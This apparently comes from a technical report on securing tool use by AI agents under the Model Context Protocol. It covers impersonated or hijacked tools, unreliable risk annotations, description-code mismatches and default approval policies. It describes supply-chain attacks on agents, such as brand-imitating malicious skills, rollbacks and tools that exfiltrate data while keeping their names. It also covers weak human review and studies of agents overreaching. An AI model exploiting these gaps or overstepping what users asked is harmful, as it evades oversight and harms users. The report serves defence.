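Skills provide the clearest evidence of deliberate imitation. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious. A single actor, who used a template to imitate known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity observed. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

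Someone else can also take over a name without copying it. Li and Gao found 516 registry listings that linked to GitHub account names that anyone could have registered, because their owners had abandoned or changed them. A new owner would inherit the listing, and any rule that treats the tool as trusted based on its name would still apply.

### What the remedies prove

The easiest fix is to put the server's name in front of the tool's name, so that a rule for `send_email` on the company's own mail server doesn't apply to `send_email` on another. This prevents accidental clashes as long as the host uses the full name throughout. In 2025 Li and Gao found that Cursor showed the model full names but ignored the server part when it made the call. If two servers offered `send_email`, Cursor called the one listed first, even when the model had chosen the other. Cursor's developers acknowledged the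 behaviour and classed it as a functional issue.

Even a correctly handled server name only identifies an entry in the host's settings. It doesn't show who runs the server now, and it would not have revealed the moves to new addresses that Kraishan found.

A fingerprint shows whether a tool's definition has changed. The host runs the definition through a function that turns any text into a short code, and stores the code. Changing even one letter of the definition will almost certainly produce a different code. The fingerprint has to cover the whole definition. The security scanner mcp-scan fingerprinted only tool descriptions, and *SchemaCaps* found that it gave no warning when a tool gained a new argument but kept its description. A fingerprint also can't show who wrote the definition.

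Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures and version numbers to MCP. Their scheme works like this:

1. The publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and makes the other public.
2. The publisher signs each tool definition with the private key. The signed definition includes the name, description, input schema, version number and the permissions the tool needs.
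3. The host checks the signature with the public key. It can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or wrong.
4. The user approves the tool, and the host stores the version number and a fingerprint.
5. If a newer version appears, or the content changes under the same version number, the host asks the user again.

If an older version appears, the host logs a warning and follows the policy its operator has set. That would help with the `create_repository` rollback. Even if the older definition had a valid signature, the host would detect the rollback from the version number, as long as it fetched the definition again before sending the call.

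A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's private key approved this exact definition. The host still needs a trustworthy way to get the right public key, or an impostor could sign with their own. The signature also covers only what the publisher wrote about the tool, not the code that runs on the server. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts uploading private documents while keeping its name and version number. To catch such changes, they suggest including a fingerprint of the formal description of the service behind the tool. That would catch a change in the service's interface, but not a change in the code that leaves the interface the same.

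| Method | Who published this? | Is it unchanged? | Is it safe? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tool name | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Server name and tool name | Only which server entry the host will use | Not shown | Not shown |
| Fingerprint of the definition | Not shown | Yes, for the definition | Not shown |
| Signed, versioned definition | Yes, if the host has the right public key | Yes, for the definition | Not shown |

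The last column has the same entry in every row because a careless publisher can sign a dangerous tool, and a tool whose definition hasn't changed may have been risky from the start. The old version of `git_diff` would have passed every check in the table. These methods let a maintainer rely on an earlier judgement about a tool, but someone still has to make that judgement well.

Checks on where tools come from are also less developed than checks on the tools themselves. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compared existing defences for MCP and found that most focus on tools, with persistent gaps in protection for hosts, network connections and the supply chain through which people obtain servers.

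### When names are good enough

Classifying tools by name still has advantages. Looking up a name takes almost no time. CARE's fixed checks took about a third of a millisecond per command, compared with 46 milliseconds when a language model judged every command. A list is also easy to audit, because a manager who wants to know why an agent could send an email without asking can find the rule, see who added it and correct it. And the same name gets the same classification every time, so a maintainer can test a rule before relying on it.

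Lists of tool names work best for a small, fixed set of tools that one organisation controls. If a company runs the example agent's mail and repository servers itself, it decides when to rename a tool, can read the code behind each one, and can ensure no two share a name. It can also update the taxonomy in the same change that updates the tool. A list of names is sensible for those tools, although `run_shell` would still need checks on each command.

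When an agent connects to public servers, other people choose the tool names and can change them at any time. The host should therefore at least tie each rule to a particular server and a fingerprint of the tool's full definition.

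## Can a tool's own statement of its risk be relied on?

Tool authors can revise an MCP tool's annotations in the same release that changes the tool, so the annotations should be easy to keep current. But many tools have none, and there is little evidence on whether the existing ones are correct. Authors also write the tools' descriptions, and these failed to match the code in about one tool in ten. A host can reasonably use an author's annotations if its operator has reason to think the author is honest and careful. For anything that must not happen, the host needs a control that works even when an annotation is wrong.

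### The four annotations

MCP has had four yes-or-no annotations since March 2025.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if the author omits it | What a host might do with it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Read-only (`readOnlyHint`) | The tool doesn't change anything | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| Destructive (`destructiveHint`) | The tool may delete or overwrite things as well as add them | True | Show a warning first |
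| Idempotent (`idempotentHint`) | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry safely after a failure |
| Open-world (`openWorldHint`) | The tool may deal with outside people or systems | True | Check the results for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent labels apply only to tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a host that follows them will assume that an unlabelled `read_file` tool can change files, delete them and reach the outside world.

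"Destructive" here means the opposite of "additive", which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. `send_email` adds a message and deletes nothing, so its developer could honestly label it non-destructive, although nobody can take the email back. The same label would fit `create_repository`, even in the version that made new repositories public by default. None of the four labels matches a category such as "send", "publish" or "pay", so a taxonomy with those categories needs another source of information.

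The open-world label also depends on where the tool runs. In the Model Context Protocol's schema reference, web search is an open-world tool and a memory tool is not. But for a tool that reads a company's shared files, "outside" could mean beyond the company network or beyond the user's own machine, and the tool's author has to choose one meaning for all customers.

### Why hosts must distrust the labels

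Under MCP's rules, clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The protocol does not prevent someone from labelling a tool read-only when it deletes files.

According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the rule came out of a dispute over the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who had written the proposal, went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display name. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring clients to distrust hints by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

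The compromise left Spahr-Summers's question partly open, and the cautious defaults make it more important. A host that follows them already assumes that an unlabelled tool is destructive, so labelling it destructive adds no information. Only the reassuring labels (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and closed-world) change the host's assumptions, and these are also the labels that could let a harmful call through if they were false.

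So the labels are most useful when people already trust the server. A company that runs both the server and the host can read the code behind each label and correct mistakes. On a stranger's server, the labels can still help people see what a tool is meant to do, or serve as one piece of evidence among several. For example, if a tool called `get_report` is the only one on its server without a read-only label, someone should find out why.

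### The appeal for upkeep

Suppose the developer of `create_repository` adds an option that makes a repository public. If the company using the tool keeps its own list of labels, someone there has to notice the new option and work out what it does. The developer already knows what it does and can change the code, the input schema and the annotations together. Every host then receives the new labels the next time it fetches the tool list. The labels also stay with the tool if it is renamed, because they are part of its definition.

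Some developers have automated part of this work. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes tools whose effect the company records as read, write, delete, search or execute. Its software sets the four annotation fields from that record when it registers the tool, so nobody has to fill them in by hand. Someone still has to correct the record when the tool's effect changes.

Developers can easily neglect to annotate their tools. MCP's own example server exists to demonstrate the protocol's features to other developers, yet only one of its 18 tools had annotations when *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) proposed annotating them all. The project accepted the change in May 2026, nearly four months after olaservo submitted it and more than a year after annotations became part of the protocol.

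Nobody has followed annotations across releases to see whether authors revise them when a tool changes. The closest evidence concerns the descriptions of whole servers in the MCP registry. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* cites work by Bharti that tracked 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. Kraishan's figure of 36.4% is higher, but it covers the registry's whole history and includes only servers with more than one version. Many of the descriptions may not have needed changing. Still, the fact that authors can update an annotation when a tool changes is weak evidence that they will.

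Authors also can't account for changes in a tool's surroundings that they know nothing about, such as wider account permissions.

### How many tools have annotations

The largest count comes from Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on July 27, 2026, and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their tool lists. About half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Of these tools, 26.0% had no annotations and 61.7% had all four.

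Much of this coverage comes from a single publisher, which supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four fields on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no annotations and 30.3% had all four. Two other studies found even lower coverage.

| Sample | Tools | Share with no annotations |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
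| Randomly drawn servers that run on the user's machine | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Tools in a study of security weaknesses | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The third row is from *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*. The same study found that only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, so a maintainer who judges coverage from popular servers will overestimate it. The last row is from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026).

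Whether a tool has annotations also seems to depend more on the developer than on the tool. Of the 194 randomly drawn servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. A maintainer can therefore usually tell from one tool whether a server's other tools have annotations, but not whether anyone thought about each tool individually.

Trofimov and Novikov's figures imply that about four in five of the large publisher's tools had the same labels: read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. If those tools all look up information online, the labels may well be right. But they come from a template, so a tool that did something different would get the same labels.

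The destructive label is the one most directly about risk, but it is much less informative than its coverage suggests. Developers had set it on 65.8% of the tools in the census, though most of those tools were also labelled read-only, which makes the destructive label meaningless. The label applied to only 12.9% of all tools and marked 3.1% of all tools as destructive. Excluding the large publisher hardly changes these last two figures (11.7% and 3.2%).

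In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read all the code in 40 repositories and judged 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) to be destructive. Their sample is different, and their definition is broader than MCP's because it includes sending messages and moving money, but the gap is still too large for 3.1% to serve as an estimate of how many tools need watching.

A missing label is less harmful than a falsely reassuring one if the host applies the cautious defaults. An unlabelled tool that only reads files would cause unnecessary prompts, but a tool falsely labelled read-only could delete files without a prompt. Coverage figures count false labels as well as correct ones. Trofimov and Novikov never called the tools to compare their labels with their behaviour.

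### Do authors' statements match the code?

Researchers have checked descriptions much more thoroughly than annotations. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in the programming language Python. They compared what the model sees (the tool's name, input schema and description) with what the code does. Their checker works like this:

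1. It finds the place in the code where the developer registers a tool, and extracts the description.
2. It collects the tool's main function, the project's other functions that it calls, up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations such as network requests.
3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent. In a separate prompt, it asks whether they are inconsistent.
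4. If the two answers agree, including on the type of mismatch, the checker accepts them. If they differ, it asks the model to compare the two explanations and decide.

Asking both questions made a large difference. The researchers labelled 400 of the tools by hand and compared the results.

| Method | Flagged tools that really had a mismatch | Mismatches found |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Ask only whether they are consistent | 95.88% | 47.21% |
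| Ask only whether they are inconsistent | 78.80% | 100% |
| Ask both, then settle disagreements | 96.00% | 97.46% |

With the full method, Shi and colleagues found mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of the 17,030 they could check. Most of the tools they could not check had no description. They found at least one mismatch on 35% of the servers.

The true share of wrong descriptions is probably a little higher, because the 97.46% overstates the share of mismatches the checker finds in ordinary use. The checker had flagged half of the 400 hand-labelled tools, but it flagged only one in nine overall. It missed five mismatches among the 200 labelled tools it passed. If it missed the same proportion of the roughly 15,100 tools it passed in the full set, there were about 380 more mismatches. About 13% of the descriptions would then be wrong, and the checker would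 have found about 83% of the mismatches. Five misses are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that the checker can pass a tool whose description is wrong.

Many of the mismatches have little to do with risk. In the most common type, at 35.4%, the code didn't do something in the tool's description, so an agent that picks the tool will often just fail at its task. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or just under 3% of the tools checked. These include changing stored data or file permissions, sending data elsewhere and using a lot of computing resources. Some of the other mismatches were risky too, as these real cases show.

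| Description | What the code does | Consequence for a risk label |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Converts a local PDF file to text | Uploads the PDF to an outside service | "Closed-world" would be wrong |
| Runs database queries "safely" on salary data | Runs any database command and saves the changes | "Read-only" would be wrong |
| Submits an order to an exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking | "Not read-only" would be right, but the promised safeguard is missing |
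| Repeats a message | Also returns a secret key stored on the server | "Read-only" would be right, but the call exposes the key |

The last two rows show why a tool's description and annotations can differ in accuracy. A tool can have a correct annotation and a dangerously incomplete description. The reverse can happen if a developer describes a delete function accurately but copies a read-only label from the tool next to it. Shi and colleagues didn't examine annotations, so their 9.93% is not an error rate for MCP's four labels.

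I expect annotations to need correcting less often than descriptions, because annotations answer four yes-or-no questions and most changes to a tool leave those answers the same.

 

Mistakes in a tool's annotations may last longer than mistakes in its description. A misleading description can send a model to the wrong tool, and the developer may hear about it. But a wrong annotation has no visible effect in a host that ignores annotations, as most of the hosts Yao and colleagues examined do.

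Yao and colleagues also come closest to testing annotations directly. At least 10.6% of the tools they judged destructive were labeled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. Some of those labels may be correct by MCP's definition, because Yao and colleagues count sending messages as destructive. But a company that wants to approve every email still couldn't rely on such labels to identify the tools that need approval.

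### Stale text and deceit

A developer may misdescribe a tool without meaning to deceive, by changing the code and forgetting to update the description, describing a feature they never finished, or leaving out a side effect they consider unimportant. A developer may also lie to get a harmful tool approved. Shi and colleagues counted mismatches regardless of intent, so their figures don't show how many were deliberate. Descriptions of missing features were common, which suggests that carelessness explains a good part of the mismatches, since someone hiding a harmful function has no need to claim a feature the tool lacks.

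Their figures don't show how many descriptions were stale, meaning once accurate but no longer so, either. Finding out would require comparing the descriptions with earlier versions of the code. For example, the tool that was described as providing weather forecasts but returned exchange rates might have changed later, or its description might have been wrong from the start because of a copying error.

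The two causes need different remedies. An honest developer can fix a stale statement once someone reports it, and can prevent many others by checking descriptions against the code before each release. Shi and colleagues recommend that developers maintain descriptions and code together, and that registries ask for evidence that they match. Mismatches also cluster, with 8.27% of the servers accounting for 60.3% of them, so finding several on one server is a good reason to check the rest of its tools.

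None of this works against a dishonest operator, especially one who runs a remote server and can show reviewers different code from what the server runs. In that case, the host has to limit what the tool can access.

MCP's trust rule protects mainly against deceptive labels. It allows a host to act on labels from a trusted server, but a trustworthy developer can still mislabel a tool. For example, labelling the MCP project's own `git_diff` tool read-only before its security fix would have been an honest mistake.

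### Proposals for richer annotations

Several developers want annotations to cover more than the current four questions. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group in April 2026 to discuss their proposals. The charter listed six proposals and put four on the group's initial agenda.

| Proposal | Subject | Last listed status |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Trust and sensitivity annotations | How sensitive data is and where it goes | Draft, April 2026 |
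| Comprehensive tool annotations | Labels for governance and user interfaces | Draft, April 2026 |
| Tool resolution | Checks on a particular call before it runs | Draft, April 2026 |
| Model preferences for tools | Which models suit a tool | Draft, April 2026 |
| `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint` | Three separate proposals for single labels | Proposal, March 2026 |

The specification of July 28, 2026 includes none of them and still has the original four annotations. The group can only make recommendations. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidelines, a proposal enters the formal process once a working group or the core maintainers agree to sponsor it.

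Developers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote the trust and sensitivity proposal after running into gaps while operating MCP themselves. The proposal also has trial code, a Python library that kapil8811 submitted in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The library lets a server's developer state whether a tool handles health records, financial data or passwords, where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome could be. This would help with `send_email`, because the present labels give little information about what leaves the company.

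A fixed label for a merged tool such as GitHub's `pull_request_review_write` has to assume its riskiest operation. Tool resolution adds a check before each call, so the server could give a different answer for each operation. The group is also considering whether to let annotations change between calls and whether to label results separately. But more detailed labels would give authors more to keep current, and the answers would still come from the server.

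The maintainers have suggested some questions for judging such proposals, including what a client would do differently because of the label and whether the label helps a client reason about several tools together. The most demanding question is whether the proposal is for a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. A label that is useful only if it is true is a contract, and the maintainers want the software that controls permissions, connections or execution to enforce it.

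The main use of the existing read-only label is to let a host skip a confirmation prompt, which is safe only if the label is true. If the server is trusted and the tool can do little harm, an occasional wrong label may be acceptable in exchange for fewer prompts. A company that needs to be certain `read_file` can't change its files should run the tool under an account without write permission.

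## What should happen when an agent calls an unclassified tool?

The safest rule is to block an unclassified tool until someone has reviewed it. In a fresh installation, most open-source hosts instead run any tool a connected server offers. Asking a person to approve the call is a sensible compromise if that person reads the prompt, but people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. The best default therefore depends on how much damage a call could do and who is available to answer.

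An unclassified tool may be new or renamed, or it may come from a server the user has just connected. Suppose the example agent's mail server adds a tool called `sync_contacts`. It might copy addresses from the company directory into the agent's address book, or it might upload the customer list to an outside service. The host has to decide how to handle the agent's first call to the tool before the tool has been classified.

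### Five possible defaults

| Default | What happens to `sync_contacts` | Main weakness |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Block | It doesn't run until someone classifies it | Harmless work stops too |
| Ask | A person sees the call and decides | The person may approve without reading |
| Allow | It runs | If it does harm, nobody had a chance to stop it |
| Allow in a sandbox | It runs with limited access to files and the network | Many tools need the access that the sandbox removes |
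| Send to a classifier | A model decides whether it runs | The model can be wrong |

A host can block a tool by refusing the call or by hiding the tool from the model. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, hides the tool, which Google's *Policy engine* describes as more secure. Hiding it also keeps the agent from planning around a tool it can't use.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Sandboxing suits a tool that converts files on the user's own machine, but it does little for `sync_contacts` if the mail server is remote. The host can cut the connection, but it can't limit what the server does after receiving a request.

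### Fail-safe defaults

Blocking calls to unclassified tools applies the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless someone has given permission. E. Glaser suggested the principle in 1965, and Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, arguing that people will fail to think some things through in a large system, so refusing access by default is safer.

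The main argument for blocking unclassified tools is that people are more likely to notice when a tool has been left off the list. If a host runs only approved tools and a maintainer forgets to approve `sync_contacts`, the agent's call fails and someone complains. If a host runs everything except the tools on a block list and the maintainer forgets to list `sync_contacts`, the call succeeds, and nobody has a reason to check the list until someone discovers the damage.

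Saltzer and Schroeder also listed a competing principle, psychological acceptability, under which a protection mechanism should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. A host that blocks or questions every new tool can violate this principle, and its users may then switch the protection off. Saltzer and Schroeder considered their principles warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but isn't necessarily wrong.

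### Do people read the prompts?

Asking a person to approve a call to an unclassified tool means nothing runs without consent, but this is a fail-safe default only if the person is prepared to refuse. Evidence is mixed on whether people are.

The testers that Anthropic hired stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is the most worrying result. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission prompts. Users may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but the gap suggests that many of them read a question when it seems worth answering.

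Being careful with code doesn't seem to be enough to make developers check agent actions before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. That could be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but it gives little reason to think that warning people will fix the problem.

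Reviewers of agent-written code also became more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and they wrote fewer comments. This is only indirect evidence, because the agents may have improved over the same period and reviewing code is a different task from answering a permission prompt.

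People without a software background did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those actions that went too far.

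Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and had reason to refuse the action in more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a longer run of technical ones. If a host asks about every unclassified tool, its users will be in a position closer to that of Anthropic's testers, because most of the prompts will be about harmless calls.

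A host can't assume that showing fewer prompts will make people more careful. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. The groups didn't see the same set of prompts, and some participants joined later without random assignment, so the rules may not have caused the whole difference.

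The wording of a prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files, as with `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code the script contains. A prompt about `sync_contacts` would have the same fault if it showed only the tool's name. It would be more useful if it also showed where the contacts would go and that the tool was unclassified.

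A host also shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a classification, because a user clicking "yes" to `sync_contacts` five times is little evidence of what the tool does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, advises against reading repeated approvals even as a stable preference, since the user may have been tired or short of time.

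### What most hosts do now

Yao and colleagues provide the best measurement of current defaults. They looked at both servers and hosts, because either can prompt the user. A host can show a prompt before it sends a call. A server can send the user a question through the host using an MCP feature called elicitation, but only if the host supports it.

On the server side, the researchers took the 200 most popular of the 17,554 suitable code repositories in the official MCP registry, plus 800 chosen at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. It looked for verbs such as "delete" in names, destructive annotations, descriptions of permanent effects and confirmation steps in the code. Language models then read the code for 366 of the flagged tools and judged 269 to be destructive. Two people checked a sample of 60 tools and agreed with the models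 about the type of confirmation in 58 cases. They disagreed with the models more often about what counted as destructive, and each time they thought the models had been too strict.

| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
| :--- | :--- |
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
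| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't pass on the question | 0.2% |
| Asks the user, and refuses without an answer | 0.5% |

The first two rows total 90%, with a margin of error from 82% to 95%. The split between them is much less certain. In the third row, a tool might refuse to delete a file unless the call contains `confirm=true`, which the model can add itself.

These estimates include a correction for tools the extractor missed. To count them, Yao and colleagues had language models list every tool in 40 of the repositories. The extractor had failed to flag 265 of the 319 destructive tools (83%). It never found 131 of these, often because the developer had registered them in an unusual way. A host wouldn't have that problem, because it gets the full list from the server. But the extractor flagged only 54 of the 188 destructive tools it did find. A company that used similar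 rules and allowed every tool they didn't flag would be allowing most of its destructive tools.

Servers that do ask the user often let the tool run anyway when the host can't pass on the question. In the 1,000 repositories, 168 tools use elicitation by default before a destructive action, and 130 of them can still run in that case. One database server in the registry, for example, has a tool that asks for confirmation before deleting a whole database, but goes ahead if the host doesn't support elicitation. The developer of another server, for mapping software, turned off its confirmation by default on the grounds that hosts already ask about destructive calls.

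Yao and colleagues traced an ordinary MCP call through the code of 41 popular open-source hosts and found that most don't ask the user for approval before running it. The hosts were 25 applications and 16 agent development kits, which programmers use to build their own agents.

| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Number of hosts |
| :--- | :--- |
| Ask the user | 7 |
| Decide from the tool's annotations | 1 |
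| Send the call to a classifier | 1 |
| Run it with no approval step | 32 |

The 32 include all 16 development kits and 16 of the 25 applications. Twelve of the kits let programmers add an approval step or a check of their own, so an agent built with one of these kits may well ask for approval, but only if the programmer thought to add this.

Finally, the researchers paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. The call would run without enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs where the host was an application, and in 74.9% of the pairs across all 41 hosts. In most of the remaining pairs, the host prompted the user for approval. Servers rarely made up for a permissive host, because so few of them prompt the user at all.

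Each host counts equally however many people use it, so the pairs don't represent users or calls. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the share for applications from 60.7% to 47.5%. The researchers determined how those seven behave from their documentation, not their code.

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger group in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers. Only 37.2% had a step that holds a tool call until the user approves it. The count includes steps that are off by default, so the share that require approval in a fresh installation could be lower.

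A far more common control, found in 77.2% of the applications, was a list of servers or tools that the user can switch on and off. Once the user switches an item on, it runs without further approval. If the switch covers a whole server, a tool that the server adds later may be on before anyone has seen it. One in five applications had neither an approval step nor a list.

### What a stricter default would change

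Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if hosts or servers changed their defaults. The table gives their results for the 25 applications.

| Change | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Harmless flagged tools that trigger a question |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |

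Passing on servers' questions helps little because most destructive tools never send one. Asking for confirmation before calling any tool that lacks a label suggesting it is safe helps far more, and is consistent with MCP's assumption that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with labels that make them look safe.

That figure depends on the extractor, which missed many tools. When the researchers added the missing ones, the unapproved share for all hosts rose from 5.4% to at least 10.6%, because some of the added tools also had reassuring labels. So even the strict default would probably let about one in ten destructive tools run without asking for approval.

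The last column shows the drawback of the strict default, which would raise the share of pairs in which a harmless tool triggers a question from about a third to more than four fifths. These figures cover only tools that the extractor flagged and the reviewers then judged not to be destructive. The study has no equivalent figure for the much larger number of harmless tools that the extractor never flagged. It also measured whether a person gets the chance to refuse a call, not whether anyone reads the prompt.

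Servers, rather than hosts, could require approval. If every destructive tool refused to run without the user's answer, none would run unapproved, but 71.0% of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal. In some of those pairs, the user would already have approved the call in the host, but the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts signal to servers that they obtain human approval, so that a server would refuse only when nobody had asked the user.

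### When asking is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows how the value of a prompt depends on the reviewer's attention. Asking is better than allowing when

chance of harm × chance the reviewer stops it × loss > cost of a prompt

The numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose 2% of calls to unclassified tools would cause harm, each harmful call costs $400, and each approval prompt takes $0.50 of a reviewer's time. If alert reviewers stop half of the harmful calls, prompting saves 0.02 × 0.50 × $400 = $4 per call, eight times what it costs. If tired reviewers stop only 5%, it saves $0.40 per call, and the company would do better to skip the prompt. Prompting breaks even if reviewers stop 6.25% of harmful calls.

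Both assumed stopping rates are close to rates researchers have observed. Yan's participants stopped somewhat more than half of the overreaching actions when they saw every prompt, and Anthropic's testers stopped about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. Early in a session, those testers stopped about 17%, and at that rate a prompt would have saved $1.36 with the same assumed harm and loss. The same prompt could therefore be worth showing early in a session but not after the user has seen 50 or more.

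To compare asking with blocking, we also need to assume that a harmless call does $10 worth of useful work. Blocking loses that work on the 98% of calls that are harmless. The table shows the expected cost per call, assuming that reviewers never refuse a harmless call.

| Default | $400 loss, alert reviewer | $400 loss, tired reviewer | $40,000 loss, tired reviewer |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
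| Allow | $8.00 | $8.00 | $800.00 |
| Ask | $4.50 | $8.10 | $760.50 |
| Block | $9.80 | $9.80 | $9.80 |

Asking is the cheapest choice when the reviewer is alert, but slightly worse than allowing the call when the reviewer is tired. If the possible loss is $40,000, asking a tired reviewer is better than allowing the call, but blocking it is much better than either. A company that can't rule out a very large loss from `sync_contacts` should therefore block it until someone has examined the tool, even if asking would cost less than allowing the call.

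Blocking also looks better when the work can wait. If the agent can finish the task another way, or someone can classify the tool within the hour, a refused call costs much less than $10. In this example, if blocking the call loses less than about $8 of work, it is better than allowing a call that could cause a $400 loss.

The formula leaves out the effect of one prompt on the next. Each question about a harmless tool may make the reviewer a little less likely to stop a harmful call later, so a prompt probably has a larger downside than the time it takes to answer. Hosts can limit this effect by prompting only for calls that could do serious harm, and by having someone classify a new tool properly when it first appears instead of asking about it at every call.

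### How real systems treat unknown tools

The table compares how several hosts treat an MCP tool when the user has set no rule for it. The defaults come from Yao and colleagues, except those in the Claude Code and GitLab rows.

| Host | Default | Exception or fallback |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Blocks if no user is present |
| Codex CLI | Ask | Runs tools whose annotations suggest low risk |
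| VS Code | Ask | Runs tools labelled read-only, and those on sandboxed servers |
| Crush | Ask | Runs the tool if no user is present |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Send to a classifier | Turns to the user after repeated refusals |
| GitLab's agent platform | Allow | Gives the agent no tools if the rules service fails |
| Goose, Open WebUI | Allow | Pass on a question if the server sends one |
| Cline, LibreChat, n8n | Allow | None for servers' questions |

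When an agent runs unattended, such as overnight, a host that would normally ask the user about a call has to do something else. Gemini CLI blocks the call, and Codex CLI did the same in a test by Yao and colleagues, but Crush, another command-line coding agent, approves it automatically. Claude Code's auto mode ends the run if its classifier refuses three calls in a row or 20 in total. A maintainer who tests a host only interactively could miss these differences.

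GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that sorts tools into read, write and delete, and by default asks before running write and delete tools. It also states that a tool with no rule at any level runs without a prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the first default, but it probably refers to tools without a category. If the service that looks up the rules fails, the agent gets no tools. That strict default guards against a failure people would have noticed anyway, whereas a missing rule can go unnoticed for months.

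The default can also come from someone the user doesn't know. In Docker's agent software, an agent's author can set the default to "autonomous", which runs every tool call without asking the user, who may have downloaded the agent from the web. According to Docker, the user's own setting always takes precedence, so a cautious user or company should choose a setting before running anyone else's agent.

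Administrators can also set a strict default for a whole organisation. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives an example policy that blocks every tool that isn't read-only. Administrators don't have to list the tools that write or delete, and the policy covers new tools as they are added. It still depends on accurate information about which tools are read-only.

### A middling score is also a policy

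Some systems give an unknown tool a risk score instead of a rule, but choosing the score amounts to choosing whether to allow, check or block the tool. CARE, the command checker from the section on names, gives an unknown command 0.35, between its scores for writing a local file and fetching something over a network. With the thresholds that Liu and colleagues chose, the command runs unless there are other warning signs. A score of 0.50 would have raised the total to the level at which CARE consults a language model. In the version without a language model, it would have blocked every unknown command.

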